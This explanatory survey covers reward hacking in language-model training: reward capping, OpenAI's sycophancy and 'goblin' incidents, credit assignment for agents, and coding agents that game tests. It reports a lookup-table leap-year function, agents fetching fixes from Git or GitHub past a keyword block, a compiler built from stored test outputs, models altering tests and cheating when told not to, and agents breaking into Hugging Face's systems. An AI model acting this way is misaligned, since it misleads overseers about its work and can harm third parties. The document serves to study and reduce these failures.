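Better reward models help less than their test results suggest. Wang and colleagues describe work on reward models that reason before scoring. These did better on test comparisons, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once an assistant was trained on their scores. Retraining the reward model on the assistant's latest answers slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) changes how the assistant is trained instead. Resetting the reference model during training worked better than the usual KL penalty. The paper also proposes penalising large gradients, which steers the assistant towards solutions where the reward model should be more accurate.

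### Capping the score

If the reward model goes wrong mostly at very high scores, the developer can stop paying extra for them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, have the reference model answer the same prompt and use

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

as the reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer, according to the reward model. Raising the lead from 0 to 1 raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. Early progress earns a lot, and extreme scores earn almost nothing more.

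Fu and colleagues found that the predicted probability tracked the judgements of another language model up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) likewise cites research that traces the harm to high-scoring answers that the original model rarely writes. Capping the reward also helps with a problem seen in Atari games, where very large rewards destabilise the network that predicts returns.

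The table shows results for Gemma2-2B, a small language model, after one pass through the training prompts. The win rate is against the assistant before reinforcement learning, judged by DeepSeek-V3 and corrected for length. MT-Bench is a test of conversation scored out of ten.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
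| Score divided by its running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Average of several reward models' weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of the lead over the reference answer | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score produced nonsense. One assistant, asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, wrote of "celestial gardens" and "cosmic threads". Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with a trip to Las Vegas, praised the beaches without comparing prices. Normalising the score, the remedy for large rewards in Atari, did not help, probably because it sets no upper limit on the reward. Clipping may have failed because its upper limit follows the running mean, so it rises with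 the assistant's scores.

The comparison probably makes capping look better than it is, because the drift penalty in these runs was very weak. With $\beta = 0.005$, a capped reward that starts at an average of 0.5 could still rise enough to offset the penalty for a divergence of up to 100, while choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a divergence of only 10. At that setting, the cap does not rule out hacking and mainly slows further changes to the assistant once its scores are high. When Fu and colleagues trained on the raw score and raised the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy score fell and the win rate improved.

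They report that capping barely improved the best version of the assistant reached during training. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so the developer is less likely to stop training too late. During a second pass through the prompts, the win rate held up with the sigmoid but fell with the two next-best methods.

Results on other models were mixed. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with raw scores but stayed stable with capped ones, while Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either. Under GRPO, which doesn't use a network to predict returns, Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw scores, winning about 84% of comparisons, compared with 81% with capped scores. Llama 3.1-8B's win rate declined under GRPO even with capping, to about 62%, compared with 74% under DPO. Two of the researchers judged 200 answers from one of the capped runs and found win rates of 70% and 71.5%,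 close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

Capping also discards information. A lead of 4 earns 0.982 and a lead of 8 earns 0.9997, so the assistant has little reason to turn a good answer into an excellent one, even when the reward model is right about the difference. Capping makes the assistant cautious too, as squashing did in Atari. A style that always leads by 1 earns 0.73, while a style that leads by 6 half the time and trails by 1 the rest of the time earns an average of only 0.63, despite its higher average lead of 2.5.

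### A thumbs-up for flattery

Caps and drift penalties limit how far an assistant can pursue a score. They help less when wrong answers consistently score slightly higher than right ones. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

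OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once and chooses their weights. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

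A modest change in the weights can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest answer wins by 0.6 on the main signal and loses by 0.7 on user feedback. If feedback has 40% of the total weight, the honest answer leads by 0.08. At 50%, it trails by 0.05. OpenAI has not published its weights or an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

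A short time horizon also contributed to the failure. OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, but if the answer encouraged a bad decision, the harm may come weeks later. A higher discount factor would not help, because the training episode ends with the answer.

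The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage, so it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. It could not provide the independent check that the win rate had provided for OpenAI Five. The launch process did not include a test for flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

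OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then added tests for flattery to its launch process and said behaviour problems could now block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer some users an early trial version.

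### A reward for goblins

The second case began with a harmless habit that OpenAI rewarded unintentionally. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward for playing it well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

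After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, which did not seem alarming at the time, and no test result had dropped and no training measure had jumped. OpenAI found the link to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4, when the mentions had become more frequent. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

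OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblins became more common without them too, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, and OpenAI reused some of these answers as examples for later training, which strengthened the habit. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

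A drift penalty is a poor way to catch such a habit. If the share of answers that mention a goblin rises from 0.1% to 1% and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only about 0.014, far below the divergence that useful training requires. Capping the score would not help much either, because a small bonus for a word can affect ordinary answers as well as those with extreme scores. And once answers with goblins are used to train the next model, the habit may be part of the reference model itself.

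OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered answers with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company wrote an instruction for its coding tool Codex telling the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* reprints the instruction.

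## Language-model agents rewarded at the end of a task

A chat assistant is scored after a single answer, but a language model working as an agent can take dozens of steps or more, such as searching an online shop, comparing products and choosing a size. In many such tasks, the agent gets one reward at the end, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks. They observed that a single final result becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, and that researchers respond by producing signals for individual steps.

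Much of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text-based household simulation where the agent has up to 50 steps to find, clean, heat or cool objects. WebShop is a simulated online store where the agent usually has 15 steps to buy a product that fits a description. BrowseComp-Plus contains questions that take a long series of searches through a fixed collection of documents to answer.

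### Four attempts at one task

Many developers train these agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024. PPO needs a value network to predict returns, and for a language model that network can be as large as the agent itself. GRPO replaces the value network with a comparison of several attempts at the same task.

Suppose the agent tries a shopping task four times and receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean $\mu$ is 0.5 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is also 0.5. The advantage of attempt $i$, whose reward is $R_i$, is

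$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

which gives +1, −1, −1 and +1. The training program then makes everything the agent wrote in the two successful attempts more likely, and everything it wrote in the two failed attempts less likely. Like PPO, it limits the size of each update.

Every step of an attempt receives the same credit. If the agent opened the wrong product during a successful attempt and had to go back, that mistake gets +1. If it made nine good choices in a failed attempt and then bought the wrong size, all ten steps get −1. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, because useful steps occur more often in successes. But the longer the task, the harder it is to separate the effect of one step from the effects of the others.

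The comparison also ignores progress within an attempt. In the example, the agent's chance of success is 0.5 at the start and may be 0.95 once the right product is in the basket, so confirming the purchase adds only 0.05. GRPO still compares the result with 0.5.

If all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time will have at least one success in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts.

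### Comparing steps across attempts

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues published RUDDER, a forerunner of the attempts to divide this credit, in 2019. It trains a separate network to predict the final return from the steps so far, and rewards each step by the change in that prediction. If the predicted return stays at 0.5 while the agent looks around and rises to 0.9 when it finds an apple, the agent receives 0 for looking around and 0.4 for finding the apple. As in potential-based shaping, a detour that lowers the prediction and then restores it adds no net reward.

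GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues published in 2025, gets step-level credit without a prediction network. It looks for places where several attempts at a task show the agent the same observation, such as the same page of search results. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula:

$$A^{\text{step}}_t = \frac{g_t - \mu_{\text{same}}}{\sigma_{\text{same}}}$$

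Here $g_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards, and $\mu_{\text{same}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{same}}$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps with that observation. GiGPO multiplies this value by a fixed weight and adds it to the attempt's ordinary advantage.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the agent visits the results page twice in a successful attempt. On the first visit, it opens the wrong product and succeeds six steps later, for a return of 0.74. On the second, it opens the right product and succeeds two steps later, for a return of 0.90. In a failed attempt, the agent visits the page once and gets a return of 0. The three clicks get step advantages of 0.48, 0.91 and −1.39, whereas GRPO would give both clicks in the successful attempt the same credit.

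In Feng and colleagues' own comparison, a model with 7 billion parameters completed 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks with GiGPO and 77.6% with GRPO. On WebShop, it completed 72.8% of tasks with GiGPO and 66.1% with GRPO. Some later papers quote 75.2% for GiGPO on WebShop, possibly from a version that does not divide by the standard deviation.

Comparing steps by matching their observations can mislead, because two attempts may reach the same page after different histories. For example, only one may have already ruled out half the products. HGPO, a later method by He and colleagues, therefore also considers recent history. A step that no other attempt shares cannot be compared.

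Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, deliberately create the comparisons. The agent tries the first few steps several times, and the program then runs several continuations from each state reached. Suppose three openings lead to state A, from which one of four continuations succeeds, and one opening leads to state B, from which three of four succeed. The average success rate over the openings is 0.375, so the opening that reached B gets +0.375 and those that reached A get −0.125. An opening can get credit even if the continuation attached to it fails. The program compares each continuation only with others from the same state.

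Du and colleagues report success rates of 96.1% on ALFWorld and 82.6% on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model. They took their GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers. Their method needs an environment that can restart from intermediate states and a set of successful example attempts. Training starts near the end of these examples and moves the starting point backwards, so part of the gain may come from this curriculum.

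### Judging steps in hindsight

Once an attempt has succeeded, the agent's own model can help judge which steps mattered. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, base their method, HCAPO, on a theory from 2019. The theory multiplies the return by the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $h$ is the probability of that action given how the attempt ended. If the agent opens the fridge 20% of the time, but 60% of the time in attempts that end with the apple from the fridge, the ratio is 3. If it closes a door 95% of the time whatever the outcome, the ratio is 1.

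To estimate $h$, HCAPO puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now gives to each action it took. It divides this by the average hindsight probability over the whole attempt, rather than by the original probability, and clips the result. It then adds the resulting step credit to the GRPO advantage.

This shortcut can change how the steps rank by credit. If the attempt consisted only of opening the fridge and closing the door, the average would be 0.775. Opening the fridge would get a ratio of 0.77 and closing the door 1.23, although only opening the fridge mattered. HCAPO limits the damage by setting negative step credit to zero in successful attempts, but an obvious step can still get more credit than a decisive one.

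With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, 13.8 and 7.7 points above GRPO. It beat GiGPO by at most one point, less than the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues ran HCAPO with GiGPO's settings and copied the other figures from earlier papers. An optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld result to 96.9%. The agent finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. The hindsight calculation took 8.3% of training time.

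### Mixing episode and step credit

GiGPO mixes attempt-level and step-level credit in the same proportion at every step. GACA, from the paper on granularity-adaptive credit, gives step-level credit more weight when the agent's response was surprising. The rationale is that an agent with several plausible options is more likely to be facing a choice that matters.

The program measures surprise by how improbable the agent's words were under its own policy, on average per token. It divides this by the average for the attempt to get a score $c_t$, and combines the two advantages as

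$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^{\text{episode}} + \lambda_t A^{\text{step}}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1)$$

Suppose a step has a step advantage of −0.5 but belongs to a successful attempt with an advantage of +1. If the response was routine, with a score of 0.4, the step still gets +0.1. At an average score of 1 it gets −0.125, and at a score of 2 it gets the full −0.5.

The most useful evidence comes from the paper's controls on ALFWorld, which all used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same training and model-selection methods.

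| Credit used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Episode only | 85.9% |
| Step only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
| GACA's scores shuffled within each attempt | 88.5% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

Most of the improvement came from simply using both kinds of credit. Shuffling the scores, which gave the same weights to the wrong steps, worked worse than a fixed mixture, so the scores seem to identify steps where step-level credit is useful. In a separate check, two fresh responses led to different actions 18% of the time at high-scoring steps and 10% of the time at low-scoring ones.

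### Letting the agent cite its own decisive steps

In long searches, an agent's record of past steps can grow too long for its model to handle at once, so some systems have the agent replace the record with a summary. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent also cites the earlier steps that produced important evidence. If the attempt succeeds, the training program multiplies the advantage of the cited steps by a number greater than 1.

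An agent could exploit this by citing everything. Self-Credit therefore compares citations across attempts at the same question, treating two searches as the same step if they return largely the same documents:

- If at least two successful attempts and no failed attempt cite a step, its positive credit grows further.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite it, the extra credit disappears.
- If at least two failed attempts and no successful attempt cite it, its negative credit can grow.

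The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus for two model sizes. Yin and colleagues ran all the comparisons themselves. SUPO uses summaries without step-level credit. ECHO has the agent select which steps to keep and credits those steps when an attempt succeeds.

| Method | 32 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| GiGPO | 38.2% | 26.1% |
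| SUPO | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| ECHO | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% |
| Self-Credit without comparing attempts | 41.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-Credit without penalties for repeated failures | 34.9% | 26.5% |

With the smaller model, rewarding the agent's citations without checking them against other attempts did worse than using summaries alone. Without the penalties for repeated failures, the smaller model learned to search too much and often failed to settle on an answer. The agent's assessment of its steps was useful mainly as a starting point.

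The test had only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's lead over ECHO amounts to about five questions with the larger model and seven with the smaller one, averaged over three runs. On GAIA, a test of web research tasks, a different model scored 39.2% with Self-Credit and 34.3% with GRPO. GiGPO scored only 13.3%, so a method that works well in a small simulated shop may fail in open-ended search.

### Ratings and separate scoring models

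An agent can also rate its progress as it goes. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called *Self-Guide*, in which the agent writes a short assessment before each action. The program converts a positive assessment into 0.1, a neutral one into 0 and a negative one into −0.1. It adds these ratings to the final reward and uses the total in GRPO.

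This helps by separating attempts that would otherwise have the same reward. Two failed attempts can now have different totals, so the agent can learn even from a group of attempts that all failed. It does not divide credit between steps, because every step still receives the advantage of the whole attempt.

The ratings can also add up to more than the reward for success. A failed attempt with 30 positive ratings earns 3, while a success in eight steps with positive ratings throughout earns 1.8. Wang and colleagues therefore ignore the ratings for the first 40 training steps, phase them in, and phase them out again by step 80. With a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, their own GRPO baseline reached 83.6%. Most of the improvement came from having the agent write an assessment of its situation before acting, which raised the score to 92.2% without rewarding the assessments. Rewarding them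 raised it to 95.3%.

Process reward models are separate networks that score each step. AgentPRM, for example, estimates how promising an action is and how much progress it makes towards the goal. Training such a model may require people to label steps, or many extra runs from intermediate states to measure how often those states lead to success. Tan and colleagues object that human labels are costly and noisy, and Wang and colleagues add that a separate model can become inaccurate as the agent's behaviour changes.

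PPO's value network is an older kind of step-scoring model. In the results Tan and colleagues quote, PPO beat GRPO by 2.8 points on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model but trailed it by 18.4 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. An extra network can therefore make credit assignment worse if it learns poor estimates. Chen and colleagues also warn that the scores used in training and those used in evaluation may rely on the same mistaken definition of progress, in which case the evaluation would not reveal the error.

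### How much of the gain comes from better credit?

The next table gives success rates with 7-billion-parameter models and the GRPO figures that each set of researchers used for comparison.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | GRPO figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% | 77.6% and 66.1%, own runs |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% | The same, copied |
| Du and colleagues | 96.1% | 82.6% | The same, copied |
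| GACA | 98.2% | 83.6% | The same, copied |
| Self-Guide | 95.3% | 80.5% | 83.6% and 65.6%, own runs |

The differences from the copied figures probably overstate the benefit of better credit assignment. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GACA scored 96.9%, about 24 points above the copied GRPO figure of 72.8%. But its own control, which used only episode-level credit, scored 85.9%, so about 13 of those 24 points did not depend on step-level credit. Those 13 points may come from longer training, different settings or the choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the model). The experimenters evaluated the model every five updates and kept the version with the best validation score. They also trained only one model of each size, so the reported variation doesn't measure how much results would differ between training runs.

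### What dividing by the spread does

GRPO's division by $\sigma$ makes the size of an update independent of the reward's units, much as Pop-Art did for Atari scores. It also changes how much each task counts. The table shows the advantages in groups of eight attempts.

| Successes | Success, with division | Failure, with division | Success, without | Failure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
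| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.13 | −0.88 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards doubles the advantages when half the attempts succeed and triples them when one or seven out of eight succeed. Very hard and very easy tasks therefore gain influence compared with tasks of medium difficulty, as long as the group contains both a success and a failure.

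The 2025 paper *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* objects to this as a bias and removes the division. The consequence is clearest with large groups. If a task's success rate is $p$, the spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it amounts to maximising

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

instead of $p$, averaged over tasks. Raising one task from 98% to 100% then counts for 0.28, while raising another from 50% to 60% counts for 0.20. A developer who wants the most successes overall would prefer the second improvement.

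Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can be justified on hard tasks, where successes are rare and a developer may want the agent to learn as much as possible from each one. That argument does not apply to tasks the agent has almost mastered. Division also magnifies trivial differences when rewards are graded. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50 produce advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1, the same size as two complete failures and two complete successes would produce.

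### When several rewards become one total

Developers often want an agent to meet several aims, such as giving a correct answer in the right format, and add up a reward for each. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show how GRPO can lose information from the total. Suppose each of two aims earns 1 and the agent makes two attempts. If one attempt meets neither aim and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the better attempt meets both aims, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and +1. Meeting both aims earns no more than meeting one. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation and get ±0.71 in both cases.)

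GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. In the example, an attempt that beats the other on one aim gets +1, and an attempt that beats it on both gets +2. GDPO then normalises these sums over the whole training batch so that the advantages don't grow as developers add more rewards.

GDPO also gives more credit for rarer achievements. Suppose one of four attempts is correct but badly formatted, two are well formatted but wrong, and one is neither. The first three have the same total reward, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.58. Under GDPO, the correct attempt gets 0.73 and the well-formatted ones get 0.42, because correctness is rarer in this group.

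GDPO still loses some distinctions between attempts. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two attempts meet only one aim and a third meets only the other. The two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they sum to zero for every attempt. Liu and colleagues say GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward separately but of their sum only if the weights differ.

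In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with graded rewards for image captions. GRPO treats a caption that scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for completeness the same as one that scores 0.5 for both. They applied GDPO's normalisation to rewards for correctness, completeness and language quality, and reported better results than with GRPO.

In one of their own comparisons, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools in a required format. The table shows averages over five runs.

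| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division would distinguish totals of 1 and 2, but the model trained this way never learned the format, probably because correctness dominated the total. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward only from 0 to 1. GDPO puts both rewards on the same scale.

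In a comparison on coding problems, models were rewarded for passing tests, staying short and avoiding errors. Models trained with GDPO passed about as many tests as those trained with GRPO and produced fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile. Other coding agents have learned to exploit rewards for passing tests.

### What GDPO leaves to the weights

Putting rewards on the same scale does not settle how much each aim matters. Suppose four of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, and one of the correct answers exceeds a length limit that all the others meet. With equal weights, GDPO gives the long correct answer +1 for correctness and −2.65 for length, a total of −1.65. Each wrong answer gets −1 and +0.38, a total of −0.62. Breaking the length limit is so rare in this group that GDPO ranks the long correct answer below the wrong ones. Summing the raw rewards would have tied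 them.

A developer could put the correct answer ahead by lowering the weight on length to below about two-thirds of the weight on correctness, but the right weight would change whenever the share of long answers changed. Liu and colleagues also found that weights had little effect when one aim was much easier than the other. With a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a reduction to 0.25 had a clear effect.

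Applying the length reward only to correct answers worked better. In the example, the long correct answer would then get +0.23 and every wrong answer would get −1.77. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
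| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With separate rewards, both methods made the model less accurate, although GDPO reduced accuracy less. Only GDPO combined with the conditional reward improved accuracy, but it also allowed more long answers. The conditional reward gives no extra credit for brevity when an answer is wrong, a preference that Liu and colleagues had to supply themselves.

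## Coding agents: passing tests in place of working software

A coding agent is a language model that reads existing code, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Developers mostly reward it with automated tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Tests need no human rater and give an exact result. They are also harder to game than a reward model, because a confident explanation doesn't change what the program does.

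Developers can also produce tests in large numbers. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how. The team took past bug fixes from GitHub, restored each program to its state before the fix, and kept the tests that came with the fix. These tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The agent got a description of the bug and wrote its own fix. The team also created about 800,000 tasks by planting bugs in working programs.

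Tests cost less than human review, but running them still takes time and computing power. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls test execution an important bottleneck in training coding agents.

### A function that passes every test

Suppose a developer wants a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The developer tests the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, and gives a reward of 1 if all four answers are right. This function earns the reward:

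```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

The table compares it with two other functions.

| Function | Tests passed | Reward | Correct answers for 2001–2400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 4 of 4 | 1 | 400 of 400 |
| Looks up 2000 and 2024 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 304 of 400 |
| Checks only for divisibility by 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 397 of 400 |

The lookup function misses every leap year outside the tests. The third function makes only three mistakes in 400 years, but it gets 1900 wrong, which the tests check, so it earns no reward. If an agent wrote these two functions as its two attempts at the task, GRPO would make the lookup more likely and the nearly correct function less likely.

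Giving credit for each test passed would not change the order. Hidden tests would help more, because if the developer checked ten random years from 2001 to 2400, the lookup would get all ten right only about 6% of the time.

Tests can also reject correct work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later paper by the Qwen Team, describes tests that expect a spelling mistake in the output and tests that check something unrelated to the task. For some of its tasks, the team kept the generated tests that agreed best with a majority of independently generated solutions, so a mistake shared by most solutions could become the expected answer.

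### Looking up the fix

When a task comes from a past bug fix, the answer is already online and may also be in the agent's own copy of the project. Programmers record a project's history with a tool called Git, and a carelessly prepared copy includes changes made after the bug was reported. An agent can list these changes with one command and copy the fix. To prevent this, the Qwen Team removed the later history and the links to the online project. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of leading coding models, also deletes leftover Git data that could reveal the answer.

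Late in reinforcement learning, Qwen3-Coder-Next began reconnecting its copy of the project to GitHub or downloading the project again. Agents need network access to install packages and read documentation, so the team couldn't turn it off. Instead, the team blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

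Without the block, the agent learned more ways to fetch the answer as it became more capable. With the block in place, the team read transcripts and found that these exploits had practically disappeared. The average attempt also grew from 50 to 130 turns during training, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. But the block looks for particular words, so it stops only the exploits its designers have thought of, and in a later paper the team still found agents retrieving solutions.

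### Visible and hidden tests on long tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of large programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features in ways the written specification required.

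The agents improved their programs over many rounds, guided by the visible score. The experiment did not train their models, so it shows what happens when agents search for a high test score, not what they would learn from training on one. The table gives four examples.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler made from a lookup table | 97% | 0% |
| Earlier C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
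| SQL database with features that don't work together | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler built with human guidance | 97.8% | 83.3% |

A compiler translates source code into a program the computer can run. For the first compiler in the table, the agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, so its own compiler translated nothing. This was the same shortcut as in the leap-year function, on a larger scale. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler, but the search program selected the lookup table because it had a higher visible score.

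Such deliberate exploits were rare. The database failed in a more typical way. It had separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering results. Each feature worked alone, but a query that used all three failed because the features did not share the information they needed. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores a reward-hacking gap, although much of it comes from unfinished or badly designed software.

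The gap tended to be larger on longer tasks. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points (28 in the paper's abstract) for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Part of this increase may come from having fewer tests per line of code. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or one per 96 lines. The long tasks averaged 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or one per 844. The experiment therefore can't separate this effect from the effect of task length.

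Adding visible tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but in the C compiler task more tests increased the gap by 25 points. Extra tests seem to help when they check something the agent can build but previously had no reason to.

A large test suite can leave out a whole kind of behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the human-guided compiler using a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, all of them valid. The compiler handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones it should have rejected. Its score of 83.3% on the hidden tests somewhat overstates its quality, because about half of those tests came from the same suite.

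### Do more capable models exploit tests more often?

In SpecBench, nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but those with lower scores on a general-knowledge exam failed more of the hidden tests. Even the strongest models did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the newest models were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways. Some changed the tests or the scoring code, and others found the answer used to check their work. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in less than 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks, where it could not see the whole scoring function.

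When METR asked the models about their cheating, their answers acknowledged that it went against the user's intentions, so misunderstanding the task does not explain it. Telling models not to cheat does not reliably stop them either. In *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a small comparison of models from 2024 and 2025, o3 exploited its tasks most often, frequently even after being told not to. Claude Opus 4 did so less than the older Claude 3.7, so newer models are not always worse.

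By June 2026, a model's measured ability could depend largely on how cheating was scored. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider these figures robust. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

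In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues counted how often an agent improved a visible measure but not the real one, and found that the ranking of models depended on the task. On code for graphics processors, the rate was 84% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% for GPT-5.1-Codex. On algorithm problems, it was 33% for Claude and 56% for GPT-5.1-Codex.

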